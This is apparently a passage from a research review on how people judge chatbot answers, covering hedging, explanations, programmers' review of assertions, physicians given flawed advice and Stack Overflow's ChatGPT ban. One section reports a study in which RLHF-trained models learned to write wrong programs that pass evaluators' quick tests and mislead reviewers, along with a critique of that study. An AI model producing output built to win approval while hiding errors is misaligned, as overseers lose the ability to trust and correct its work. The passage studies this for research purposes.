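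The longer explanations, of about a hundred words, made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers.

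Length may affect experts differently, because they can check what they read. Extra sentences mostly reassure a lay reader, but they give a programmer more chances to notice a mistake. The little evidence available suggests length matters less to experts. When researchers cut OpenScholar's literature reviews to about the length of the human ones, scientists liked them almost as much as before. At Purdue, ChatGPT's answers to the 517 questions were about a quarter longer on average than the human ones, and more than three quarters of them contained repeated, irrelevant or unnecessary material. Participants in the user study rated the human answers as more concise and mostly preferred them. Neither result cleanly tests the effect of length in technical answers, which would require comparing the same solution with and without padding.

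### Expressed doubt

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded. An answer could begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and each step down lowered people's confidence, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. In the longer versions, the doubt also changed the reasoning. For example, one unsure answer to a physics question included an argument that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. The bare answers differed only in the statement of confidence, so comparing them isolates the effect of the wording well.

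The exact phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by each of many phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

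All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only 25 judgements. Chance could therefore easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Chatbots that express doubt can also improve people's decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their answers were more accurate.

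Whether hedging helps depends on whether the model hedges in the right places. Suppose that a model says "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its correct ones, and "I'm sure it's" before the rest. If readers behaved as in the table, they would accept

The share is about 80% for the correct answers (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.04) and 46% for the wrong ones (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.04).

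Readers would accept 88 per cent of answers, good or bad, from a model that always sounded sure. If the model hedged at random, they would accept fewer, but would still reject good answers as often as bad ones.

Models have some information about whether their answers are right. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right from wrong with a score of 0.75 to 0.78, against about 0.6 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers then selected, from the ratings they had already collected, the cases where the stated confidence matched the internal confidence. In these cases people were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better. This is probably because a lay reader who recognises that the model may be wrong still doesn't know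 the right answer. A programmer who reads "I'm not sure", by contrast, can look the function up.

### Citations

A citation might raise acceptance because the reader can follow it, or merely because it looks scholarly. There is little direct evidence here. According to a summary by Sohn, Hong and Park, earlier work by Ding and colleagues showed that citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant, and that trust falls sharply among people who check and find a mismatch. The summary appears in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study presented in November 2025.

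Their own experiment had six participants, who answered general-knowledge questions with help from a chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each answer linked to a source that either supported it or was unrelated, and half began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source 70 per cent of the time when the answer began that way and 30 per cent when it didn't. When they opened it, they adopted the answer 58 per cent of the time if the source supported it and 16 per cent if it didn't.

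People may plausibly open the sources when they doubt an answer, then use what they find to decide. But the figures are hard to reconcile. Together with the overall adoption rates, they imply that participants who did not open the source adopted about 62 per cent of answers with a matching link and 99 per cent of those with an unrelated one, though they should have had little way of knowing which kind of link they had. The study had so few participants that Sohn and colleagues are right to call the results preliminary.

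The pilot also measured only whether people clicked a visible button. The scientists who rated OpenScholar's reviews had far more reason than the pilot's participants to care about references, but seldom mentioned them.

### Explanations in code review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how much explanation an AI should give with its verdict on code. They recruited 34 people online who knew Python, about half working developers and a quarter students. Each person used advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o to review nine real proposed code changes in an open-source project and decide whether to accept them.

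For three of the proposals, participants saw only the AI's verdict, "accept" or "reject". For another three, they also saw its review comments, which averaged about 320 words. For the last three, they saw the verdict, the comments and highlighted passages in the code, and could hover over each passage for a further explanation. The explanations added about 470 words.

| | Verdict only | With comments | With comments and detailed explanations |
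|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Followed the AI's verdict | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Average time per proposal | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

Participants reported the most trust in the version with the fullest explanations but most often followed the version with only comments. Gao and colleagues conclude that trust did not correlate with following the AI's recommendation. They suggest that detailed explanations earn trust but also give developers more to disagree with. In line with this, all the written remarks expressing disagreement or uncertainty about the AI's reasoning came from the version with the fullest explanations, including one from a participant who noticed that the AI's argument contradicted its verdict.

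The data are too limited to support the conclusion about correlation. It comes from comparing the averages of three conditions, which have a positive correlation of about 0.6. Three points are far too few to establish a relation or rule one out. A proper test would check whether individuals who stated more trust also followed the AI more often, and the paper doesn't report one.

The crossover between the two fuller versions is also uncertain, because neither the difference in trust nor the difference in agreement was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After the same correction, trust was still significantly higher with full explanations than with none, and agreement was still significantly higher with comments than with none. A programming mistake also made some sets of proposals appear more often in one condition than another. The 12-point drop in agreement amounts to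 12 decisions out of 102, so an uneven spread of a few contentious proposals could have produced it.

Reading time casts further doubt on the idea that people examined the detailed explanations and found fault with them. At the 240 words a minute assumed earlier for ordinary reading, comments and explanations together would take

(320 + 470) / 240 ≈ 3.3 minutes

or nearly 200 seconds, before anyone looked at the code. Participants took 166 seconds on average for the whole task. Many of them must have skipped much of the explanation, so the higher trust may partly reflect the fact that an explanation was available.

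If people did look harder, their decisions didn't improve by the study's own standard. The AI's verdict matched the project's actual decision in all nine cases, so anyone who overruled it was counted as wrong. Participants overruled it in 23 per cent of cases with full explanations and 11 per cent with comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that disagreement may be a sign of better-calibrated trust. That is possible, but showing it would require cases where the AI was wrong, which they recommend adding in future work.

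### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The order of the features depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the effects. Evidence counts for more when it comes from a randomised change to one feature rather than a correlation, when the result has been repeated, and when the judges are programmers assessing code rather than lay people assessing trivia. No feature has the best evidence on every count.

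| Rank | Feature | Kind of evidence | Who judged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expressed doubt | Several experiments | Mostly lay people | Large fall in confidence and reliance |
| 2 | Code comments | One experiment | 91 people, two thirds with at least two years' programming | Large rise in perceived helpfulness |
| 3 | Length of explanation | One experiment with three models | 179 lay people | Rise in confidence, with no better detection of errors |
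| 4 | Reasons for a verdict | One experiment with flawed assignment | 34 people who knew Python, about half developers | Rise in stated trust and agreement compared with a bare verdict |
| 5 | Citations | A pilot, and earlier work at second hand | 6 people in the pilot | Uncertain |
| 6 | Readability, tone and layout | Correlations and stated reasons | Developers and students | Unknown |

Expressed doubt ranks first because its effect is large and appears across different models, questions and measures. We are less sure that the effect is as large for experts, who have their own grounds for accepting or rejecting an answer. For programmers, the evidence is strongest for comments. Comments rank above length because experienced programmers clearly responded to them, while shortening OpenScholar's answers only slightly reduced their acceptance among scientists.

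The features developers talk about most come last because these experiments did not vary them separately. The GDPval researchers came fairly close to doing so when they told GPT-5 to check its work and its layout, but that instruction probably improved the content too.

A direct test would use correct and incorrect answers to the same programming questions, each written in two styles, one like ChatGPT's and one like a terse forum post, with the same code. Programmers would say whether each answer was correct, then whether they would use it. If polished prose made them accept more of the correct answers but no more of the wrong ones, it would be helping them understand. If it raised both rates equally, it would be persuading them without informing them, as length did with the lay readers.

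## How often experts accept answers that are subtly wrong

Readers can find a clearly written wrong answer as acceptable as a right one, so they have to rely on their own ability to spot a chatbot's mistakes. Participants in the Purdue study missed 39 per cent of errors, but there were only 12 of them and five wrong answers. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 86 Python programmers, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

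An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the program must satisfy and raises an error if the condition fails. Some researchers have proposed that developers review a model's assertions instead of its much longer program, and let the computer check the program against them. This approach works only if developers can recognise a wrong assertion.

Two thirds of the participants were professional developers, and most had between one and ten years' experience. Each participant read ten short functions with descriptions of what they should do, and was told to assume that the functions were correct. For each function, they judged whether an assertion described its behaviour accurately and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Half of the assertions were wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for earlier research, so the researchers had not planted the errors.

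Participants accepted 74 per cent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 per cent of the wrong ones. If we allow for repeated raters, as we did for the earlier studies, the 95 per cent range for the second figure is roughly 42 to 56. Random guessing would have caught about as many errors, but would also have rejected half of the correct assertions. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 regardless of whether the assertion or their judgement of it was right.

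### An assertion that compares values instead of positions

One of the functions checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model's assertion for it, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
assert not result or any(
    abs(i - j) < threshold
    for i in numbers for j in numbers if i != j)
```

Here `result` is the function's answer, true or false. If `result` is true, the assertion requires that some pair of numbers in the list differ by less than the threshold. The condition at the end, `i != j`, stops the code from comparing a number with itself.

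However, `i` and `j` are the numbers in the list, not their positions, so the condition skips every pair of equal numbers. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 2 and the threshold is 1. The two 2s are zero apart, so the function correctly returns true. The assertion skips that pair, checks only pairs that are 3 apart, and raises an error even though the function is correct. The assertion works correctly on lists without repeated numbers. Programmers usually use `i` and `j` for positions, which may be why the line looks right.

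(The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returned false would pass. Kaufman and colleagues treat this as incompleteness, which participants rated separately.)

Only 18 per cent of the participants who judged the wrong assertion for this function rejected it. The paper gives results for five functions, which we can turn into acceptance rates:

| What the function does | Correct assertion accepted | Wrong assertion accepted |
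|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Finds two numbers closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% |
| Checks matching brackets | 18% | 18% |
| Picks a number from a range | 61% | 40% |
| Tests a condition on three integers | 82% | 25% |

In the top three rows, participants accepted the wrong assertion about as often as the right one. These rows are extreme cases, because the researchers picked them for the largest gaps in accuracy between the correct assertion and the wrong one. Each percentage also comes from few people (the exact figure for the threshold function, 17.6 per cent, is what 3 out of 17 would give). Still, they show that an average of 49 per cent can combine errors that nearly everyone catches with errors that nearly everyone misses.

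### How the programmers decided

Most of the assertions came with a comment in plain English. Before collecting the data, Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would help people judge the assertions. The comments didn't help, even when they described the assertion exactly.

Vague comments, which left out a condition that the assertion contained, may have done harm. Accuracy was 54 per cent with these comments and 63 per cent with no comment, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The rise in confidence is fairly well supported, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker. The significant difference in accuracy was between vague and exact comments (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple tests), and the researchers call the drop below the no-comment level anecdotal. Comments that were wrong in other ways had no clear effect.

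Participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Reading more slowly may have helped them catch errors, or they may have already noticed something odd and spent the extra time confirming it.

In a follow-up study, ten more people, seven of them professional programmers, talked through their reasoning on five assertions each. They judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an input that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the input to confirm it. So if an error doesn't make people suspicious, they may never try an input that would expose it.

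These programmers often compared the assertion with the function's description piece by piece. This works well when the assertion leaves something out. For example, one participant quickly noticed that an assertion was "missing the integer criterion". But it works badly on the threshold example, because every part of the description has a matching part in the code, and `i != j` even looks careful.

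Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in seven of those, compared with four of the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition caused the mistakes, since people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard to follow.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that developers may lean towards accepting whatever an AI proposes. Their experiment can't test this, because it included no assertions written by people. The same imbalance appeared before chatbots existed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites research on spreadsheets in which people were much more likely to call a wrong value correct than to call a correct value wrong. The reason may simply be that finding an error is harder than agreeing that there isn't one.

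### How few errors this kind of review removes

Suppose that a team uses programmers like these to review a model's work, and that each reviewer just says yes or no. They accept 74 per cent of correct items (*a* = 0.74) and 51 per cent of wrong ones (*m* = 0.51). If 10 per cent of the items are wrong to begin with, the formula used earlier for source labels puts the share of wrong items among those accepted at

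0.10 × 0.51 / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.74) ≈ 0.07

If half of the items are wrong, it is

0.50 × 0.51 / (0.50 × 0.51 + 0.50 × 0.74) ≈ 0.41

The table gives the same results for 1,000 items, with a third row for a stronger model that is wrong 4 per cent of the time.

| Wrong before review | Correct items accepted | Correct items rejected | Wrong items accepted | Wrong items rejected | Wrong among accepted |
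|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 370 | 130 | 255 | 245 | 41% |
| 10% | 665 | 235 | 51 | 49 | 7% |
| 4% | 709 | 251 | 20 | 20 | 3% |

The reviewers reject about half of the wrong items, but they also reject a quarter of the correct ones, so the error rate among the items they accept is only a little lower than it was in the original set. When 10 per cent of the original items are wrong, 235 of the 284 items they reject are correct.

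The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of wrong items for each correct one:

odds after review = odds before review × *m* / *a*

For these reviewers, *m*/*a* is about 0.69, so a review cuts the odds of an error by just under a third, regardless of the model's accuracy. A perfect reviewer would have an *m* of 0 and remove every error. If a reviewer accepted right and wrong items equally often, the ratio would be 1 and her reviews would leave the odds unchanged, however many items she rejected.

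If two reviewers with the same rates made their mistakes independently, adding the second would bring the 10 per cent down to about 5, but together they would reject 45 per cent of the correct items. In practice the second reviewer would help less, because both would probably miss some of the same errors. Ninety per cent of participants, for example, missed the error in the assertion about shared list elements.

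These calculations assume that *a* and *m* stay the same as errors become rarer. That may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, since someone who has just read thirty correct items in a row might well check less carefully.

### Models trained to win approval

Kaufman's programmers judged whatever mistakes the models happened to make. More worryingly, training could make a model's mistakes harder to see. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook some errors, the chatbot gets rewarded for errors of that kind.

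Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models that are now outdated. One answered questions about long passages, and 35 people recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote Python programs, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write their own tests and run the code.

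| Wrong answers judged correct | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The percentages cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair. The evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's work, either. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it, 558 seconds compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests.

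The researchers trained the programming model on test results rather than direct human ratings. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. A program that handles easy cases but fails on hard ones therefore earns full reward, and a person who runs a few quick tests will accept it too. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas before training its wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

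Other researchers have since found serious faults in the reading experiment. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens (word fragments), when the passages averaged about 5,000. According to their later version, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

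When Chandna and colleagues repaired these faults and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50 per cent in the original study. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they had withheld the passage to imitate human raters who have no time to check it.

I think the critics are right that we can learn little about ordinary RLHF from the reading experiment. A company might well have raters in a hurry, but it would be unlikely to train a model to answer questions about text the model isn't given. The programming result is more convincing. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained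 most of the effect.

The critics question how the model became misleading, but they did not repeat the human evaluations or dispute that people were misled. The students approved 48 per cent of the trained model's wrong programs. They had ten minutes for each program and a computer to run it on.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional references. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted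 errors in three of the six cases.

Three other physicians, who didn't know which group was which, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the group with flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower overall (95 per cent range 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points lower on the leading diagnosis alone.

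Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the loss on the other three cases must have been about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

However, the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct advice, which presumably helped it, so the 14-point gap reflects both the harm of being misled and the loss of useful help. A physician who ignored ChatGPT completely might also have scored below 84.9.

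In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) can separate the two because they recorded physicians' answers before showing them any advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answers with passages from its sources and could change their own. Any errors in the advice were ones the system made itself. Overall, the advice raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

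In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (65 per cent) and abandoned it in 17. The sources seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

This doesn't prove that the passages persuaded the physicians, who rated them after seeing the answer. Physicians already inclined to accept the answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the passages. Still, the reference failed as a safeguard, even though the physicians had it open and were asked about it directly.

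We calculate from the reported counts that the system's answer was wrong in about 12.5 per cent of the decisions. Physicians who accepted every answer would therefore have been right about 87.5 per cent of the time, five percentage points more than they were using their own judgement. They rejected some wrong answers but also many right ones, much as Kaufman's programmers did.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help physicians decide which answers to doubt. Seventy-two physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent range 1.4 to 13.9).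 Warnings on the right cases seem to help, but a person or, as in this trial, other models must first identify those cases.

### Does experience protect?

How well Kaufman's programmers judged had no detectable link to their years of programming, knowledge of Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models. But nobody in the study was older than 42, and few seem to have had more than ten years' experience, so it was a poor test of how well veterans judge.

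The clearest sign of protection against wrong answers comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

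| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced readers resisted bad suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but their accuracy still fell by 37 points. The suggestions were only scores, without the fluent explanation a chatbot gives.

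Experts can resist wrong advice without recognising that it is wrong, by ignoring advice in general, and there is some evidence that they do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored. The novices followed the AI more when it was wrong, but they were more accurate overall, because the AI was mostly right and the tutors sometimes overruled it. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), earlier work by Jussupow and colleagues found the same in medicine, where novices were easier to mislead and experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice.

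General scepticism does not make the answers an expert accepts more likely to be right. Suppose one of Kaufman's programmers starts rejecting a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong answers she would have accepted. Her *a* falls from 0.74 to 0.59 and her *m* from 0.51 to 0.41. She accepts fewer wrong answers, but because *m*/*a* is still 0.69, the answers she accepts are as likely to be wrong as before.

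Real discernment would lower *m* more than *a*. Skilled quiz players may have some discernment. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), high-skill players' reliance on an AI teammate was better calibrated than low-skill players', with a gap of 8 per cent compared with 22 per cent.

For programmers, knowing the particular code may matter more than years in the job. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method by themselves and another with a chatbot's help. The researchers then planted four errors in each, and five in a third method that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find the errors by reading.

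The programmers found 88.5 per cent of the errors in their own code, 80 per cent in the code they had produced with the chatbot, and 67 per cent in the unfamiliar code. Each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5 per cent more time per error found, while each extra point of self-rated programming skill, on a scale of 1 to 5, was associated with 37 per cent less. This suggests that years of experience are a poor measure of skill. It doesn't mean that programmers get worse with age, because the experience figure compares people who gave themselves the same skill rating.

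All of these detection rates are well above 49 per cent, even for unfamiliar code. The tasks differ in several ways, but it probably matters a lot that Oertel's participants knew every method contained errors and only had to find them. Kaufman's participants had to decide whether there were any errors, as anyone reading a chatbot's answer must.

### Code that nobody ran, and clocks

Kaufman's participants answered an online survey, and the paper mentions no way for them to run code. A working developer would run the assertion, and the threshold example would raise an error the first time a list contained two equal numbers. She might then break the function to suit the assertion, but she would at least know that one of them was wrong. The 49 per cent therefore describes what people catch by reading, and developers with good tests should do better.

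How much running the code helps depends on the tests. The faulty assertion would look correct if tested only on lists without repeated numbers, and a programmer who doesn't suspect the mistake has no particular reason to try a list with repeats. Wen's evaluators missed many errors even though they could run code.

Time limits also make the results harder to apply to ordinary work. Wen's evaluators used all three minutes allowed for reading-comprehension questions and more than nine of the ten allowed for programs, so at least some would probably have kept checking with more time. The physicians in the 2025 trial had about twelve minutes for each patient. Chanda's participants had no access to textbooks or colleagues, and the researchers expected them to finish all 16 questions in half an hour.

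More time helps only if people use it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), non-experts researched whether a language model had answered specialist questions correctly. In one round they could spend more than 20 minutes, but few did.

These experiments also contained far more errors than a good model now makes. Half of the assertions in Kaufman's study were wrong, as was half of the advice that one group of physicians received. Participants who find several mistakes in an hour have more reason to be suspicious than a developer whose chatbot has been right all week. None of the experiments varied the share of wrong answers to measure how it affects the rate of missed errors.

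## What happened to machine-written answers on Stack Overflow

Participants in laboratory studies rarely have to use the answers they choose. On Stack Overflow, the asker has a program that doesn't work and can try an answer on it before marking the answer as accepted. The asker may not know that a machine wrote the answer, and researchers had set up this situation well before ChatGPT existed.

### A bot that answered questions about git

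In *Among the Machines* (2016), Murgia and colleagues describe a bot they built to answer Stack Overflow questions about error messages from git, the tool most programmers use to track changes to their code. The bot posed as an ordinary user in the first run and revealed that it was a machine in the second. It worked the same way both times, but users reacted quite differently. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers rated the answers more positively when they seemed to come from a person.

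Besides the label, the questions and the people asking and voting also changed between the two runs. Some git errors are much harder to explain than others, so a few awkward questions could have made the declared bot look worse. Murgia and colleagues could have avoided this by randomly choosing which version of the bot answered each new question. They would also have needed to keep the two accounts equal in reputation, because readers see it beside every answer.

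Users may also have objected to a bot being on the site, whatever they thought of its answers. Part of the reaction to bots seems to be social. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Reddit users were more likely to reply to an award from a human account than to one from a bot, although an award contains nothing to check for accuracy.

Some bot makers responded by hiding what their bots were. *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development* (2020) describes an experiment by Brown and Parnin in which a bot proposed 52 changes to open-source projects. The owners merged two and later reversed both. The makers of Repairnator, a bot that repairs programs, submitted its fixes from a human profile for a while so that more would be accepted.

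A bot got a friendlier reception when Wyrich and colleagues put it, identified as a bot, in a team of 11 software engineering students for 41 days. The students accepted 10 of its 14 proposals and rejected none, and they said they were no harder on it than on each other. But the bot made only simple, safe changes, such as removing unused code. Some students said they checked proposals more or less closely depending on their past experience with the sender, whether person or bot.

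### Why Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release, calling them "substantially harmful". Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise the reasons in *SOGPTSpotter*. The answers looked plausible but were often wrong, and many of the people posting them didn't know enough to check them. There were also too many for the volunteers who maintain the site's standards to keep up with.

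The ban was therefore a response to both the errors and the time needed to check for them. People usually need some time to write a wrong answer, which limits how many appear. With ChatGPT, anyone could post one in seconds, and an expert might need several minutes to find the mistake.

Ma, Chen and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT explains how to undo a recent change in git. It recommends `git delete commit`, which doesn't exist. Someone who only reads the answer may find it convincing, but an asker who runs the command immediately gets an error.

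Because of the ban, nobody can simply look up how often askers accepted ChatGPT's answers. Moderators deleted many of the answers they recognised, and the public archive leaves out deleted posts. Any that remain were never recognised or reported, and they have no label.

### Did askers start answering?

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, looked for indirect signs of ChatGPT in 2.5 million answers from the year before its release and the year after. They classed users with at least ten posts in the year before the release as consumers if at least 80 per cent of those posts were questions, and as producers if at least 80 per cent were answers.

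The researchers used a method called interrupted time series. They fitted a straight line to the weekly figures from before the release and extended it to show what would have happened if the old trend had continued. Then they measured how far the real figures departed from that line:

outcome = *a* + *b* × week + *c* × (0 before release, 1 after) + *d* × weeks since release

Here *a* and *b* describe the trend before ChatGPT's release, *c* is the sudden jump at the release, and *d* is the change in slope afterwards. The method can show that something changed at the end of November 2022, but not what caused it. Stack Overflow's ban came less than a week after the release, so weekly figures can hardly separate their effects.

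The average consumer's weekly answers rose by 0.175 from about 1.1, while the average producer's fell by about 0.22 from 3.8. Kim and colleagues conclude that consumers shifted from asking to answering, perhaps because ChatGPT made answering easier.

Their own breakdown of the consumers doesn't really support this. Of the 7,308 consumers who answered anything in the first year, 4,506 gave no answers in the second. The 2,802 who carried on gave almost the same number as before (2.77 each in the first year and 2.75 in the second), and only 611 people started answering. Multiplying these numbers out gives the group's total:

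before: 2,802 × 2.77 + 4,506 × 1.83 ≈ 16,000 answers

after: 2,802 × 2.75 + 611 × 2.36 ≈ 9,100 answers

Consumers therefore posted over 40 per cent fewer answers in total after ChatGPT's release. The average number of answers per user rose mainly because occasional contributors stopped answering.

The way Kim and colleagues sorted users could also have produced a jump, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Someone who asked eight questions and gave two answers in the first year counted as a consumer, but with five answers she would not have. The consumer group therefore excludes anyone who had a spell of answering before the release, but includes people who had one afterwards. This would raise the group's average just when ChatGPT appeared. The same problem in reverse would lower the producers' average. Kim and colleagues tried several other cut-offs, but always sorted people by the same year. Sorting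 them by an earlier year would have avoided the problem.

### Answers that resemble GPT-3.5's

To look for AI use, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 of the questions. They used a second program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the human and machine lists were. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Consumers' answers averaged about 0.56 before ChatGPT and rose by 0.018 at its release, while producers' scores barely changed.

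Some of the most similar pairs look suspicious. In one, the user and GPT-3.5 both begin by telling the asker to modify the code "slightly" and then make the same correction. But in another, with a score of 0.904, both explain that the "NC" in the Windows message `WM_NCCREATE` stands for "non-client", and anyone who knew the answer would have written much the same thing.

Before ChatGPT was released, producers' answers averaged about 0.62 in similarity to GPT-3.5's, higher than consumers' answers scored afterwards. Experienced people's answers resembled GPT-3.5's more closely, probably because both usually addressed the question. A rise in similarity could therefore mean that consumers were pasting in machine answers or that the weaker answerers had left. A low score also doesn't rule out AI use, since a person may thoroughly rewrite a chatbot's answer before posting it.

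### Which answers askers accepted

The share of consumers' answers that askers accepted fell by two percentage points at the release and kept falling slowly afterwards. Kim and colleagues suggest that the answers may have contained more mistakes, or that askers increasingly preferred established users. They ruled out some other explanations. Consumers hadn't moved to questions that were more likely to stay unresolved, and they faced fewer competing answers than before. Consumers did answer more hard questions over time, but so did producers.

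If machine-written answers caused the whole drop, askers must have accepted very few of them. Suppose that a share *p* of consumers' answers came from ChatGPT and that nothing else changed. Then

share of ChatGPT answers accepted = 0.343 − 0.020 / *p*

If *p* was a tenth, askers accepted about 14 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 34 per cent of the consumers' own. If *p* was a fifth, they accepted about 24 per cent of ChatGPT's answers.

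However, the results for the other users cast doubt on this explanation. The table gives the fitted values at the start of the study and the jump when ChatGPT came out. "Mixed" users both asked and answered regularly, and "occasional" users had fewer than ten posts in the first year.

| Group | Users | Similarity to GPT-3.5 at start | Jump | Answers accepted at start | Jump (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
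| Consumers | 11,324 | 0.56 | +0.018 | 34% | −2.0 |
| Mixed | 11,383 | 0.59 | +0.019 | 29% | −1.5 |
| Occasional | 883,382 | 0.57 | +0.017 | 17% | +5.3 |
| Producers | 20,650 | 0.62 | −0.001 | 40% | +2.3 |

Occasional users' answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's by almost as much as consumers' did, but askers accepted more of them. If the similarity had come from more people posting machine answers, and askers disliked those answers, acceptance should have fallen in both groups. Much of the change probably came from a shift in who was still answering. Occasional users who kept posting after ChatGPT's release were probably keener than those who left, and may have been better at answering.

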